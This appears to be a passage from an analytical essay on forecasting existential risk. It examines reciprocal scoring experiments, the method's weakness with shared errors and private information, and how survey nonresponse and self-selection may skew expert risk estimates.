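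*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses an example to explain why this method might draw out honest work. Three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same answer. A lazy guess of zero, a quick search that suggests 100 million and careful modelling that suggests 500 million would each earn the prize if everybody chose it. But if one forecaster always does the careful work, and the other two know that somebody will, they can win only by doing it too. This assumes that careful people arrive at the same answer.

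To test the method, Karger and colleagues recruited people online in early June 2021 and asked them ten questions about 30 June, such as what the oil price and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India would be. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained in three randomly assigned groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third, the control group, entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. On the main measure, the first two groups did almost equally well. Their median errors were 0.53 and 0.52 standard deviations below the control group's mean error, while the control group's own median was 0.34 below it. On a measure that used people's whole ranges, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than the group rewarded for matching the panel.

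That result covers questions about events less than a month ahead, with plenty of public data, where predicting what good forecasters will say is nearly the same task as predicting what will happen. In a second test, in August 2020, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters estimated COVID-19 deaths in the United States, overall and under 13 policies. The teams had no contact, but they ranked the policies by lives saved in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. However, their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

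The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards an error everyone shares, as the COVID-19 death forecasts illustrate. In the mathematical model that Karger and colleagues use, each person's information is centred on the truth. Suppose instead that everyone has read the same misleading papers, so their information is centred on the same wrong value. The other team's median will then be wrong by the same amount. A forecaster who repeats the error gets full marks, and one who discovers and corrects it loses money. Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong records are unlikely to expect such a bias in each other, but the COVID-19 teams were made up of people with strong records.

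The method also discourages forecasters from using information that only they have, which is a particular problem for the "other" category. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding some piece of information, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But if a danger is so obscure that each has only a 1% chance of thinking of it, the chance that all 50 miss it is 61%. A forecaster who has thought of such a danger is then more likely to win the prize if she leaves it out of her answer.

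In the 2022 tournament, the people who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities for every catastrophic and extinction risk. Weighting forecasters by that skill would have lowered the pooled probabilities, whereas weighting them by short-run accuracy would have left them about the same. There is no evidence yet that weighting by skill at predicting others' views makes the pooled probabilities more accurate. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call such measures "imperfect proxies" and would trust them only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias or help to predict real outcomes.

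### The people who never answered

Every weighting method starts from the answers received. If a panel's figures for "other" range from 10% to 70%, a weighted average must fall within that range, even if most of the specialists who declined would have said 2%.

In the 2021 survey, 75 of the 135 people invited replied, and the mean for "other" was 25%. Assuming all 75 answered that question, the mean for everyone invited would have been 14% if the other 60 had all given zero, and 58% if they had all given 100%. Both extremes are very implausible, but the replies alone can't narrow the range. These figures also exclude researchers whom Clarke and colleagues never invited.

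The tournament's experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about extinction is common in that movement. An analyst could give those experts less weight, but the rest were also self-selected, having volunteered for months of debate about extinction. One reader suspected that this attracts people who are open to unorthodox ideas, and so to arguments that the risk is high. The reader proposed recruiting academics from unrelated fields for comparison, but expected those who agreed to be unusual in the same way.

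Selection may distort the total risk more than the comparison between scenarios. In the tournament, people who gave higher probabilities for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. A panel of worried people would then raise every entry on the list, and if it raised them all by the same factor, their shares of the total would stay the same. It is not known whether "other" would rise too. A survey team could ask everyone who declines to take part one question, such as what share they would give to "other". Those who answered would still be volunteers, but one question takes a minute and the tournament took four months. A large difference between their answers and the panel's would therefore suggest that willingness to take part had shaped the result.
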